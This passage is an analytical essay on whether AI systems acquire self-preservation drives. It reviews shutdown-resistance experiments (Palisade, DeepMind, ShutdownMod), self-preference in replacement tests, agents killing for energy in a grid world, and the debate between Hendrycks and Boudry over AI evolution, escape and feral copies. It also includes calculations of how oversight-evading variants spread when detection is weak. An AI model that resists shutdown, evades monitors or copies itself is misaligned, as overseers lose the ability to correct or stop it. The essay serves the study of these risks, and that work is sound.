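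Imitation alone can teach a model to argue for its own preservation when the training examples are written for that purpose. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes fine-tuning models on replies that argue against shutdown or replacement by pointing to unfinished work and working relationships that would be lost. The researchers then held conversations with the models in 36 scenarios outside the training examples, and a judge model rated the results from 1 to 10. In one conversation that scored 8, the model argued clearly for being kept but did not refuse or deceive anyone. The experiment doesn't show how strongly ordinary text has the same effect.

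Ordinary text also describes soldiers who volunteer for fatal missions, patients who refuse further treatment, and fictional robots that try to survive as well as ones that don't. A model trained on this text learns a range of characters who differ in whether they try to stay alive. Later training and the situation described in the prompt affect which of them it imitates.

### Goals that differ from the objective

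Training changes behaviour, and several goals can produce the same behaviour. Suppose developers reward a model for writing programs that pass their tests. The model might learn to aim for what the user wants, for passing tests, or for finishing whatever it has begun. As long as users want finished programs, all three goals earn the same reward. But if a user says "stop" halfway through, a model that aims for what the user wants stops, while one that aims to finish what it has begun has a reason to carry on.

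Evolved drives such as hunger are mismatches of this kind, but we can't infer from them which mismatches to expect in a language model. Krakovna and Kramár's argument that most goals consistent with training would lead a model to avoid shutdown depends on treating those goals as about equally likely. But models spend much of their training following instructions, which may make "do as the user says" easier to learn than "finish the task no matter what".

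### Comparing training methods

Studies of models at different stages of training give some idea of what each stage does. In 2025, He and colleagues built a benchmark called InstrumentalEval to test whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Its 76 written scenarios cover evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to be aligned and deceiving people. In one, an AI system organising a climate conference learns that sceptics might disrupt the event and is prompted to consider steps that people may not notice.

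Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, gave these scenarios to 16 versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model whose developers published copies saved during training. Another AI model judged whether each reply contained instrumental reasoning. Five of the results were:

| Version of the model | Replies with instrumental reasoning | 95% interval |
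|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 25.0% | 15.8–35.5% |
| After DPO | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% |
| RLVR, step 200 | 46.1% | 34.2–57.9% |
| RLVR, step 800 | 22.4% | 13.2–31.6% |
| Final release | 11.8% | 5.3–19.7% |

Between the first version and the last, 13 scenarios stopped producing such replies and 3 started to. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. The rate also fell in a larger model from the same family, from 35.5% after supervised fine-tuning to 22.4% in the final release.

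The peak is less certain than the fall because, at step 200, a second judge model agreed with the first on only 55% of the replies, hardly better than chance. Alparslan and colleagues also cut off replies at 1,024 tokens, roughly 750 words. If later training made the model reason for longer, more of its replies may have ended before it settled on a plan, which would lower the rate even if the model's disposition hadn't changed.

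Alparslan and colleagues suggest that checking a model's mathematics or code gives it little direct incentive to preserve itself or acquire resources. That would explain why the rate did not keep rising, but not why it fell below its starting point. They add that RLVR may only make unlikely replies even less likely, without removing whatever produces them. The model might also have become less likely to write down deceptive reasoning without becoming less inclined to deceive.

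A different test gives a similar result for reasoning models. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) told models that a new AI system scored slightly higher on average than the one in use, and asked whether to switch. Each model answered once as the system in use and once as its proposed replacement, with the same scores. The researchers counted how often a model recommended keeping the old system when it was the one in use, but installing the new one when it was the replacement. Of two models built on Qwen3-30B, the ordinary version did this in 76.6% of cases, and a version that developers had trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering did it in 33.2%.

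However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training. When the researchers switched off reasoning in a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, its rate rose from 41.6% to 85.6%. In another model, the rate fell from 69.8% to 37.9% when they raised the reasoning setting from low to high. The amount of reasoning explains at least part of the gap between the two Qwen3-30B models. The test may also measure adherence to an assigned role more than self-preservation, since a model that always argues for its assigned side would score 100%.

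By contrast, *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) recounts an earlier study, from 2023, in which Perez and colleagues found that models with more RLHF training expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown in questionnaires. This agrees with the rise in OLMo after DPO, another form of preference tuning. The studies used different models and measures, and none changed only the training objective. So far they suggest that self-preserving replies can become more or less common during training, and that "reinforcement learning" is too broad a category to predict which.

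### Training models to accept being stopped

Developers can also reward AI systems directly for accepting shutdown. Raters can prefer replies that accept correction, and a task can include an order to stop and a reward for obeying it. Such training adds a term for accepting shutdown, which the objective would otherwise lack. Few animals have been selected in a similar way, though Belyaev's foxes, which he bred to tolerate human touch, come close.

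Orseau and Armstrong mention an older proposal of Armstrong's to compensate an agent for being interrupted. In the five-step example, the agent would receive 4.9 points when someone stopped it and would have nothing to gain from resisting. With 3 points it would still do better by resisting, and with 6 it would do better by getting itself stopped. The right amount is easy to work out in this example but much harder to work out for an agent that manages a company's accounts.

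The best sign that training can reduce self-preserving behaviour comes from the test about replacing one AI system with another. Most of the 23 models favoured themselves in more than 40% of cases, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in only 3.5%. Migliarini and colleagues credit safety tuning, which is a reasonable guess, but they base it on their reading of the replies, not on a comparison of the same model with and without the tuning. The rate can also rise from one version to the next, as it did from 20.3% for GPT-5.1-Chat to 61.3% for its successor, GPT-5.2-Chat.

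Preference tuning is also weak here because raters judge what a model writes. A model can learn to write that it doesn't mind being shut down without changing what it would do if it could edit the shutdown command. Migliarini and colleagues therefore compared decisions across roles rather than only asking models whether they wanted to survive. Chin thinks prohibitions added after training will not be enough if self-preserving behaviour comes from the same process that makes a model good at finishing tasks. Boudry's rule of setting the reward to zero for any resistance to shutdown would address this more directly if developers applied it to tasks where the model can actually obstruct a shutdown.

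The claim that AI systems are mostly not rewarded for persisting is therefore true of next-word prediction, preference tuning and short problems in mathematics and code, but it does not necessarily hold for AI training in general. Natural selection always favours survival and reproduction, whereas developers can quickly change a training objective. If a company rewarded an agent for every day it kept itself and a web service running, it would be rewarding persistence almost as directly as natural selection does, even if the training method stayed the same.

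## Whether AI systems themselves undergo natural selection

Besides training each model, companies choose between whole models and base new ones on those that did well. If the models that remained were simply those best at surviving and getting copied, AI systems would be under the same direct selection as organisms, and the main disanalogy between them would no longer hold. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry finds it strange that debates about AI risk pay so little attention to this possibility, because natural selection is known to produce selfish creatures and works in computers as well as in cells. But he thinks today's AI systems are still far from being selected this way.

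### Hendrycks's three conditions

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Dan Hendrycks argues that AI development will meet Lewontin's three conditions. He expects variation because armies, companies and private users will adapt AI to their different needs.

The second condition, which Hendrycks calls retention, requires only that each version resemble earlier ones. Developers often build a new model by modifying an old one. Even when they train one from scratch, they reuse designs, data and training environments that worked before. Hendrycks compares this to web browsers. Microsoft replaced Internet Explorer with Edge, which uses the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome, so Chrome's design spread even to a rival's product.

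The third condition is that some variants spread more than others. Useful systems will spread, but so will systems that only appear useful. Hendrycks also imagines two systems, one that is easy to switch off and one that a company uses for so much of its daily work that removing it would be disruptive. The company is more likely to keep the second, even if neither system has any preference about being switched off.

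These conditions are easy to meet. Hendrycks lists car designs, musical genres and legal systems among the things that evolve in this way, and none of them tries to stay alive. His prediction about AI therefore also depends on the claim that selection leads to selfishness.

### From selection to selfishness

Hendrycks calls a system selfish if it behaves in ways that spread its own information at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. He compares an agent with the rule "never break the law" to one with the rule "don't get caught". The second agent can do everything the first can and also break the law when that helps, so it will tend to get better results. Companies that use it will outcompete the others, which will have to copy it or fall behind. He thinks such traits could spread through the AI population very quickly because developers or AI systems could produce new versions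 within minutes.

Animals sometimes evolve to help each other, mainly when they are related or can return favours. Hendrycks doubts that kinship or reciprocity would protect people from AI systems, because the systems would resemble each other more than they resemble us and might eventually need nothing from us.

The example of the two agents assumes that breaking the law pays. Suppose an illegal shortcut earns a company $1 million, and getting caught costs it $20 million. The shortcut is profitable on average only if the chance of getting caught is below 5%. With stricter enforcement, the law-abiding agent does better, and companies have a reason to copy it instead.

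Hendrycks's definition of selfishness is also broad. He counts an AI system as selfish if it automates a task and leaves someone without a job, but power looms did the same to weavers. In this sense, "selection favours selfishness" means little more than that selection favours whatever spreads, which doesn't tell us whether AI systems will resist shutdown. Hendrycks accepts in an appendix that a selfish agent need not preserve itself or seek power. His examples include a bee that dies when it stings but still counts as selfish because stinging helps its genes spread.

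### More and less Darwinian change

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions, but they deny that this settles which traits will win. They use a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who argued in 2009 that a population can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. One is how accurately it copies itself. Another is whether success depends on an individual's own traits or on luck. A third is whether small changes in design have small effects on success, which lets a lineage improve gradually. Boudry and Friederich add others that matter for technology. Applied to AI, the main differences are roughly these:

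| | Typical natural selection | AI development today |
|---|---|---|
| New variants | Small, random changes | Deliberate changes, often large |
| Inheritance | From one or two parents | From many earlier systems, including rivals' |
| Who decides what gets copied | Nobody | Developers, customers and regulators |

The size of the changes from one model to the next matters because natural selection builds complex traits in small steps. If a model has a slight tendency to avoid shutdown, and its developers replace it with a very different design, the tendency may disappear before selection can strengthen it.

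Boudry and Friederich also argue that selection is less effective when companies borrow from each other, because lineages mix. This argument is less reassuring, since borrowing can also spread harmful traits. Bacteria pass genes for antibiotic resistance to other species, which helps resistance spread faster than it would by descent alone. Similarly, if one company found that a certain kind of training data made its models more profitable and harder to control, rivals that borrowed the technique could get both effects.

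### Domestication as the better model

Boudry and Friederich consider control over copying the most important dimension. Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. Many dogs became meek and obedient because breeders killed aggressive dogs or prevented them from breeding. Dog breeding met all three of Lewontin's conditions, as did the breeding of Belyaev's foxes, but the result was the opposite of what Hendrycks predicts. AI systems are in a similar position, since GPT-5 exists because people decided to build it, not because GPT-4 outcompeted other models in the wild.

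The domestication argument is only that the outcome depends on what the breeders want, so a domesticated animal or AI system can still be dangerous. Some breeders wanted fighting dogs and got them, and an army could likewise breed AI systems to be lethal.

Hendrycks anticipated this reply. He thinks the distinction between natural and artificial selection is of little use here, because competition largely determines what developers choose. If a company must copy the most profitable system or go bankrupt, it hardly matters that a person approves the decision.

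Boudry and Friederich answer with the history of aviation. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers avoid dangerous airlines and regulators punish them. Pan Am's serious security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to its bankruptcy. They make a similar case for nuclear power. They acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate because it has far more uses and its workings are harder to understand, but see no reason why this would favour selfishness.

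The aviation example shows that competition can reward safety, but this depends on customers noticing the danger and being harmed by it themselves. Plane crashes are obvious and kill the airline's own passengers. If an AI system made money for its owner by quietly evading rules that protect other people, its customers would have little reason to switch to another system.

### What Boudry and Friederich concede

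Boudry and Friederich's argument applies only as long as people control the copying. AI systems could escape that control by copying themselves without supervision, much as domesticated animals go feral when they escape and breed on their own. They agree with Hendrycks that many generations of competition for computing power and money would then probably produce systems that seek dominance and resist being switched off.

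They add that intelligent systems might plan their own evolution instead of leaving it to blind selection. This would make the outcome less like animal evolution, but it wouldn't put people back in control, because the systems would choose which traits to select for based on their own goals.

Boudry and Friederich also concede that a selfish system that understood how people were selecting it might pretend to be docile. They reply that this explanation is circular, because the system must already be selfish to have a reason to pretend. They argue that selection could produce such a system only if deceptive selfishness built up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it.

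The reply is fair if the question is whether selection would create selfishness. But a system could acquire self-preserving goals in other ways, such as from human text or by reasoning about what its task requires, and it could then protect those goals from the breeder by pretending. Charles Ofria's programs in Avida also showed that a program can evade a test without being a selfish agent that understands the test. Because those programs competed freely outside the test, they are mainly a warning about breeders who control only part of the copying.

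### A worked example with two variants

Suppose that 10% of the copies of an AI system belong to a variant that evades oversight. In each round, people or programs make new copies, which replace the old ones.

Under breeder selection, developers notice the evasive variant and make only half as many copies of it. After one round its share is

(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9) ≈ 5.3%,

and after five rounds it is about 0.3%. Under open selection, nobody intervenes. If evasive systems copy themselves 1.2 times as fast as the others because fewer people manage to stop them, their share after 20 rounds is

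(0.1 × 1.2²⁰) / (0.1 × 1.2²⁰ + 0.9) ≈ 81%.

They pass 50% after about 12 rounds. The variant and Lewontin's conditions are the same in both cases, which differ only in who controls the copying.

Developers may have partial control. Suppose they detect a share *f* of the evasive systems in each round and halve the copying rate of those, while the rest copy 1.2 times as fast. The average copying rate of evasive systems is then 0.5*f* + 1.2(1 − *f*), which falls below 1 only if *f* is more than about 29%. If developers detect 40% of the evasive systems, these shrink to about 2% of copies after 20 rounds, but if they detect only 20%, the evasive systems grow to about 26%.

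This calculation treats all evasive systems as equally easy to detect. If some are harder to detect, and new versions inherit the difference, those systems will leave more copies and *f* will fall over time. A detection rate that is high enough at the start may therefore become too low.

### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026 the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels addressed the dispute in the journal PNAS. They discuss "evolvable AI", which the abstract in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI* defines as AI systems whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. These correspond to breeder selection and open selection.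 One of their examples of an ecosystem is Tierra, where programs competed for memory and processor time.

They think some current research is moving towards the ecosystem scenario. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for instance, keeps an archive of programs that write code. It picks one, has a language model produce a new version, and tests that version on programming problems. Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that this is still breeding, because people chose the tests that largely determine which programs have descendants. He is right about who does the selecting, but the system can already produce variants without a person designing each one, so less would have to change before it could evolve on its own.

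Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also doubt that domestication will keep AI under control. Breeding cows for more milk doesn't make them better at escaping, but developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which might also help the systems deceive people or get around restrictions. Boudry quotes Müller et al. as saying that selecting for this ability would be "closing the very gap that enables human control".

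Boudry offers chess computers as a counterexample. Programmers have selected them for greater ability for decades, and although the best now far surpass any human player, they are no harder to control. But a stronger chess program can't do anything about being switched off, whereas a system that gets better at writing software and finding security flaws might. Greater ability need not give such a system a reason to resist, but it makes resistance more likely to succeed if the system already has one. Boudry is therefore right that intelligence doesn't automatically bring a desire for dominance, but Müller and his co-authors are also right that selecting for intelligence is riskier than selecting for milk production.

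Anyone can download and modify the parameters of open-weight models, so nobody controls all the copying. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry say this looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology". Even if a company selects for docility, people who adapt its models may select for engagement, getting past filters or skill in attacking computers. Boudry compares these people to the thousands who bred dogs and crops in the Middle Ages, each with their own preferences. He expects this variety to make AI systems less likely to all evolve in the same direction.

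The comparison holds as long as a person chooses to run each copy, but it also shows a limit on what breeders can do. A company can stop distributing a model that turns out to be dangerous, but it can't delete the copies people have already downloaded. So it may not be able to halve the copying of an unwanted variant the way the developers in the example do.

### What would happen after an escape

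Imperfect attempts to control evolving systems can make them harder to control. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a news release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, compares this to the way antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Suppose a million unauthorised copies of an AI system are running, and a security tool fails to recognise ten of them. If the tool deletes 99% of the others each day, about one of those will remain after three days, along with all ten that it can't recognise. If the surviving copies keep reproducing, almost all their descendants will be resistant.

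According to the news release, such systems could be dangerous without human-level intelligence, just as the rabies virus manipulates the behaviour of mammals without any intelligence. AI systems that copied themselves efficiently would also compete with people for shared resources, whatever they were built to do.

Boudry thinks some AI systems will probably go feral eventually, by accident or through deliberate release, and that eradicating them would be very hard. But he expects a long arms race, like the decades-long one between computer viruses and security software, rather than a catastrophe. Docile AI systems could help hunt the feral ones. He also points out that parasites and predators rarely drive their hosts or prey to extinction.

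Parasites are a poor comparison for feral AI systems because most parasites need living hosts. A feral AI system would need electricity and computers, so it might depend on people at first, but not necessarily forever. The cats and rats that people brought to islands are a more worrying comparison because they could live on other food after wiping out a species.

Feral AI systems would still start with the traits people had given them. A reader commenting on Boudry's essay noted that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them. Boudry similarly contrasts AI systems, which have been domesticated throughout their history, with the coronavirus that caused the COVID-19 pandemic, whose lineage had evolved in wild animals for a very long time. How much protection this offers depends on how fast AI systems could evolve. In the two-variant example, the docile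 variant fell from 90% to a minority after about 12 rounds, which software can complete much faster than dogs can.

### Rare failures and precaution

PNAS published a condensed version of Boudry's essay as a letter. He agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat but called the paper's claim about how close we are to it "overstated". Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) defended their position in July in *Reply to Boudry*.

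They argue that even breeding can go wrong, because developers will have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour, and tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures. Suppose a system fails disastrously once in every 100,000 tasks. A thousand test tasks would have only about a 1% chance of revealing the problem. If users gave the system ten million tasks a day, it would fail this way about 100 times a day.

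Boudry answers in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders have nearly always worked this way, choosing dogs by looks and behaviour for thousands of years without knowing anything about genetics. That is true, but a vicious dog can harm only the people near it, while a flaw in a model is present in every copy. Still, breeders can miss a dangerous trait in testing because it rarely appears, and this does not show that selection will make such traits more common or push models towards selfishness.

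The reply also argues that deception gives AI systems leverage over people, which could help them gain the ability to copy themselves. Boudry objects that a model's chance of being copied doesn't depend on how well it deceives a user. A moth with false eyes on its wings spreads its genes when the trick works, even though it has no intentions, but a deployed language model doesn't get copied more by telling a user something false. This is a good reason to doubt that selection explains deception by AI systems today. The objection would be weaker if developers routinely chose models by user ratings or sales and successful deception improved those figures.

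Müller and his co-authors cite preprints in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions or by exploiting security flaws in other computers. They accept that this behaviour did not evolve. Open selection can't begin unless systems can copy themselves, but a population would also need inherited differences and enough time to compete before anyone removed it.

Their final argument is the precautionary principle. They quote the 1992 Rio Declaration, which says that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. They conclude that governments should plan for the worst outcome that experts consider possible. Boudry objects that this ignores the harm that precaution can do. Denmark, for instance, suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over fears of blood clots, although COVID-19 caused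 far more clots. He accepts that catastrophic and irreversible risks may deserve special treatment.

The Rio Declaration supports Müller and colleagues' conclusion less than they suggest, because it calls for cost-effective measures and so still requires some weighing of costs. Both sides want to ban the release of AI agents that copy themselves, which would sacrifice few of AI's benefits. They agree less about how urgent the threat is.

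### Measuring when a system can evolve

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a further letter to PNAS, find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but too vague for a regulator to apply. They want developers to check whether an AI system and the software around it have five properties:

- It can copy itself or start new instances.
- Changes to its prompts, memories, tools or code persist in later versions.
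- Something produces variation, such as fine-tuning or self-modification.
- Rewards, sales, engagement or the ability to evade controls affect which versions continue.
- It has access to the outside world, for example through a web browser or rented computers.

The middle three are close to Lewontin's conditions. The other two help show whether a system could evolve without people making the copies. Rana and Singh would also require developers of high-impact agents to keep records of each system's ancestry. Before release, developers would have to show, among other things, that an agent can't acquire cloud computers or deploy itself without supervision, and that it accepts shutdown in unfamiliar conditions.

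Their letter calls for measurable thresholds, but most of those it proposes are prohibitions rather than numbers. One helpful number, borrowed from epidemiology, might be the average number of new copies each unsupervised copy makes before someone deletes it. If this is 0.8, one escaped system leads to an average of five copies in total, including itself, and then the outbreak ends. If it is 1.2, the population can keep growing, which gives selection time to act. Developers could estimate the number in a sealed test network, though it might be higher outside, where defenders are less prepared.

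### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users had grown attached to GPT-4o's warm manner and campaigned to get it back. Within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026, despite renewed protests.

Hendrycks predicted in 2023 that people would become attached to charming AI systems and object to plans to destroy them. He counts such charm as selfish behaviour because it helps the system last. Boudry and Friederich would probably explain GPT-4o's charm the way they explain the cocker spaniel's. It is simpler to say that people like cute dogs and breed more of them than to say that the spaniel's genes manipulate people by making it cute.

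The campaign kept GPT-4o available for longer, but it doesn't show that the model had a drive to survive. Users would have had the same reason to protest even if the model had been indifferent to its future. Like the thick coats of seeds that survive a fire, a trait of GPT-4o could affect its persistence without being aimed at it.

The case meets only some of Lewontin's conditions. Models differ in how warm they seem, and this difference affected how long one of them stayed in use. For evolution to follow, later models would also have to inherit the warmth. OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer after the complaints, which is some sign of inheritance, but it did so deliberately. Users and developers were both acting as breeders with different aims.

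If companies kept responding in this way, models that people find hard to give up could become more common over several generations. A drive to survive would be favoured only if acting on it kept models in service longer, for instance if models that urged their users to protest outlasted equally charming models that didn't. Developers could still select against that behaviour as long as they decided which models to run. OpenAI, for example, retired GPT-4o in February 2026 against the wishes of the people most attached to it.

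## How current models act when their continuation is at stake

Language models did not evolve from animals, so they can show whether training for other purposes produces self-preservation without an inherited drive to survive. Researchers have now put dozens of models in situations where someone is about to stop or replace them, and some of the models resisted. Shutdown resistance here means any behaviour by an AI system that prevents or delays its being stopped, whatever the cause. There are at least five possible causes:

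- The model may imitate human writing, in which people who face death usually try to avoid it.
- It may play a part that the scene suggests. A story about a computer that learns of plans to switch it off seems to call for a computer that fights back.
- Its instructions may be ambiguous. If someone tells it both to finish a task and to allow a shutdown, it has to guess which matters more.
- It may understand the order but reason from means to ends, as Russell's coffee robot does, and conclude that stopping would leave its task unfinished.
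- It may have a standing drive to keep running, which it brings to every situation, as a rat brings its fear of predators.

Imitation explains where a model learned a behaviour and role-play explains what sets it off, so both can be true at once. The explanations still predict different responses to three changes that an experimenter can make:

| Explanation | Clearer instructions | No task left to finish | Telling the model it is in a game |
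|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Some effect, since people often obey orders | Resistance continues | Depends on how people write about games |
| Role-play | Large effect if they change the part | Resistance continues if the scene is still threatening | Large effect |
| Ambiguous instructions | Resistance stops | Resistance stops | Little effect |
| Means-end reasoning | Resistance stops only if the model puts obedience above the task | Resistance stops | Little effect |
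| Standing drive | Resistance continues, perhaps more weakly | Resistance continues | Little effect, unless the model decides that the danger isn't real |

Taking away the task is the most informative change, because a model that only wants to finish its work then has no reason to resist. Telling the model that it is in a game is the least informative. Puppies don't fight for their lives when they play, and a model with a real drive to survive might also resist less if it believed it was playing.

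### Killing and dying in a foraging world

Masumori and Ikegami placed agents run by language models on a 30-by-30 grid. Moving and waiting used energy, food restored it, and an agent that ran out died. The instructions explained these rules and listed the possible actions, which included sharing energy with other agents and killing them to take their energy. The instructions did not give the agents a goal.

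In the harshest test, two agents stood side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro each attacked in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3% of trials. When the researchers added a sentence telling the agents that they were players in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's to zero, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50%.

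Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o's attacks may have reflected genuine survival instincts, since they mostly stopped when an added sentence presented the danger as a game. Role-play explains the drop at least as well, because the sentence changed the scene but not the agents' energy. The samples also seem to be tiny, as the published averages and standard deviations fit six trials per condition. GPT-4o therefore probably attacked in five of six trials without the sentence and one of six with it. If the sentence made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear about 8% of the time.

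These agents had no task, so they can't have attacked in order to finish one. But most of the rules they received were about energy, death or reproduction. A model trying to infer its purpose from those rules would probably conclude that it was supposed to stay alive.

In a second test, the agents had 20 steps to fetch treasure from the north of the grid. When the path was safe, seven of the eight models always complied. When the path led through poison that would soon kill them, compliance fell from 100% to 33.3% in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still complied every time. However, an agent that died before reaching the treasure would fail the task, so avoiding the poison could also be a way to complete it. A cleaner test would use a poison that took effect only after the agent had collected the treasure.

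The two tests together suggest that most of these models have no standing drive to survive, since such a drive should show up in both. Only GPT-4o clearly behaved as if it had one. Gemini 2.5 Pro killed for energy in half of its trials but always crossed the poison, while Claude 3.5 Haiku usually gave energy away but usually refused to cross.

### Stopping a model in the middle of a task

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave 13 models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they warned each model that asking for the next problem would shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it answered later problems, which it could do only by interfering with the shutdown. Thorstad (2026) reports in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

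Schlatter and colleagues then told the models more clearly to allow the shutdown. GPT-5 stopped resisting and o3 resisted in only 2% of runs, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72%. When they added that the model should comply even if this interfered with its task, Grok 4's rate fell only to 67%. The rate fell to 2% when they said that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction".

Chin reports about 90% for Grok 4 even under strong wording. The difference may come from where the researchers put the instruction. BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, says the original study found more resistance when the instruction was in the system prompt, where developers put standing rules, than when it was in the user's message.

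Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind investigated the cause with a similar test, counting anything except immediate compliance as a failure. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in 7% of 1,000 runs without advance instructions about shutdown, and in 84% when told in advance to allow it. When it still didn't comply, its reasoning mentioned the need to finish the task or save its progress, and often raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

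The researchers then told the model that shutdown came before everything else and explained exactly how to comply. It complied in all 1,000 runs, and again in all 1,000 when they added that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model. With the same instructions, o3 and o4-mini also complied in all of their 500 runs.

In their most useful control, Rajamanoharan and Nanda removed the conflict instead of clarifying the instructions. They ordered the shutdown only after the model had submitted its answers, and all three models complied every time. Someone who believes the models have a standing drive for self-preservation would expect at least occasional resistance here. Gemini complied in all 1,000 runs, so its true rate of resistance in this situation is probably below 0.3%.

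A one-week project published by BlueDot repeated part of the original study on o4-mini. When told to allow the shutdown, the model resisted in about 15% of 100 runs, compared with 23.4% in the original study's larger sample. Clarified instructions reduced the rate to zero.

These results have two possible readings. The models may never have been protecting themselves and only misunderstood which instruction mattered more. Or they may have worked out that a shutdown would stop them from finishing, which is the reasoning behind instrumental convergence, and clearer instructions gave them a stronger reason to obey. An agent can prefer to finish its task but still stop when asked, just as Thorstad's dog would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when he asks.

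Neither reading requires a survival drive, and Schlatter and colleagues also attribute the resistance to unfinished tasks. Which reading is right matters more for future models. If resistance comes from means-end reasoning, developers will need to make obedience outweigh the task in every situation where resisting would help complete it, including ones they didn't foresee.

Chin reports that models in the Palisade experiments resisted shutdown more when researchers told them that they would never run again. Unfinished tasks make this increase harder to explain, because the maths would remain unfinished whether the shutdown was temporary or permanent. A survival drive would explain it, but so would role-play, because a permanent end makes the scene more dramatic. Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that models did not resist being wiped once the order was clear.

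Thorstad gives four reasons for not treating the Palisade study as strong evidence of catastrophic risk. The study used only one task, that task involved no serious harm, most of the stubborn resistance came from one model out of 13, and clearer instructions can weaken or remove the resistance. The lack of serious harm is important because a model that cares about people's welfare might resist shutdown during an arithmetic task but not when resisting would cause a disaster. I find it less reassuring that most of the stubborn resistance came from one model. The three models that resisted most without instructions were also the most capable, so they may be a better guide to future models than the other ten.

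### Stop requests to 2026 models

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) covers far more tasks than earlier work. It inserts stop requests into recordings of AI agents at work, with 50 recordings from each of three collections: SWE-bench Verified (software problems to fix), Terminal-Bench 2 (computer tasks done by typing commands) and SWE-chat (real conversations between developers and coding agents). Testing seven models with six kinds of request at ten points in each recording gave 63,000 tests. The models could check whether a request came from an authorised operator before deciding whether to stop.

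The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, 11.7% on Terminal-Bench, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3%.

Doubts about who sent the request to stop explain some of the failures. In separate runs where the models couldn't check the sender, Fable 5's failure rate on Terminal-Bench rose from 0% to 23%, and Qwen's rose to 47.5%. Ignoring an unverified request can be sensible, because a model that stops whenever any text tells it to would be easy to sabotage. When Biyani and colleagues hid fake requests in material that the agents read, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 out of 32, while Fable 5 obeyed one and Qwen none.

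But some models carried on after confirming that a request was genuine. These cases made up 60.8% of the failures on SWE-chat, or just under 1% of all tests there. In one SWE-bench test, for example, Kimi K3 confirmed a scheduled shutdown but asked to postpone it because it had finished a fix but not yet submitted it. Since the model had already confirmed the shutdown, uncertainty about the operator can't explain its request, though the unfinished task can.

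Telling the model that its task had been cancelled produced the fewest failures in all three collections. On SWE-chat, the rate was 0.3%, compared with 2.7% for a plain request to stop. Means-end reasoning predicts this difference, because the model has no reason to continue a cancelled task. The comparison isn't a clean test, since the cancellation message also did not mention termination, but mentioning termination did not reliably increase resistance. A manager's order to terminate immediately led to failures in 0.4% of the SWE-chat tests, far fewer than the plain request, which did not threaten the model.

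Another AI model classified the reasons that models gave for carrying on. The most common reason was that the request seemed suspicious on Terminal-Bench (38.6%) and that the task came first on SWE-chat (25.8%). In about half of the failures on SWE-bench, the model gave no reason. A wish to keep existing was not one of the main categories. Stated reasons are only weak evidence of what caused the behaviour, but these don't support the idea of a standing drive to keep existing.

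On SWE-bench, the failure rate also rose from 0.3% to 1.2% over the course of the recordings, as more models said they had nearly finished. Stopping just before the end wastes the most work, because a fix is useless if nobody submits it. On Terminal-Bench, however, failures peaked around the middle, and on SWE-chat they stayed about the same throughout.

Models might comply because they recognise a test, but this seems less likely for SWE-chat. Two other models rated how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. The SWE-chat tests scored 0.79 on average, close to the 0.81 for real use, while the other two collections scored about 0.95 or more. The study also can't detect a model that persuades its operator never to ask it to stop.

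### Telling a model that it will be replaced

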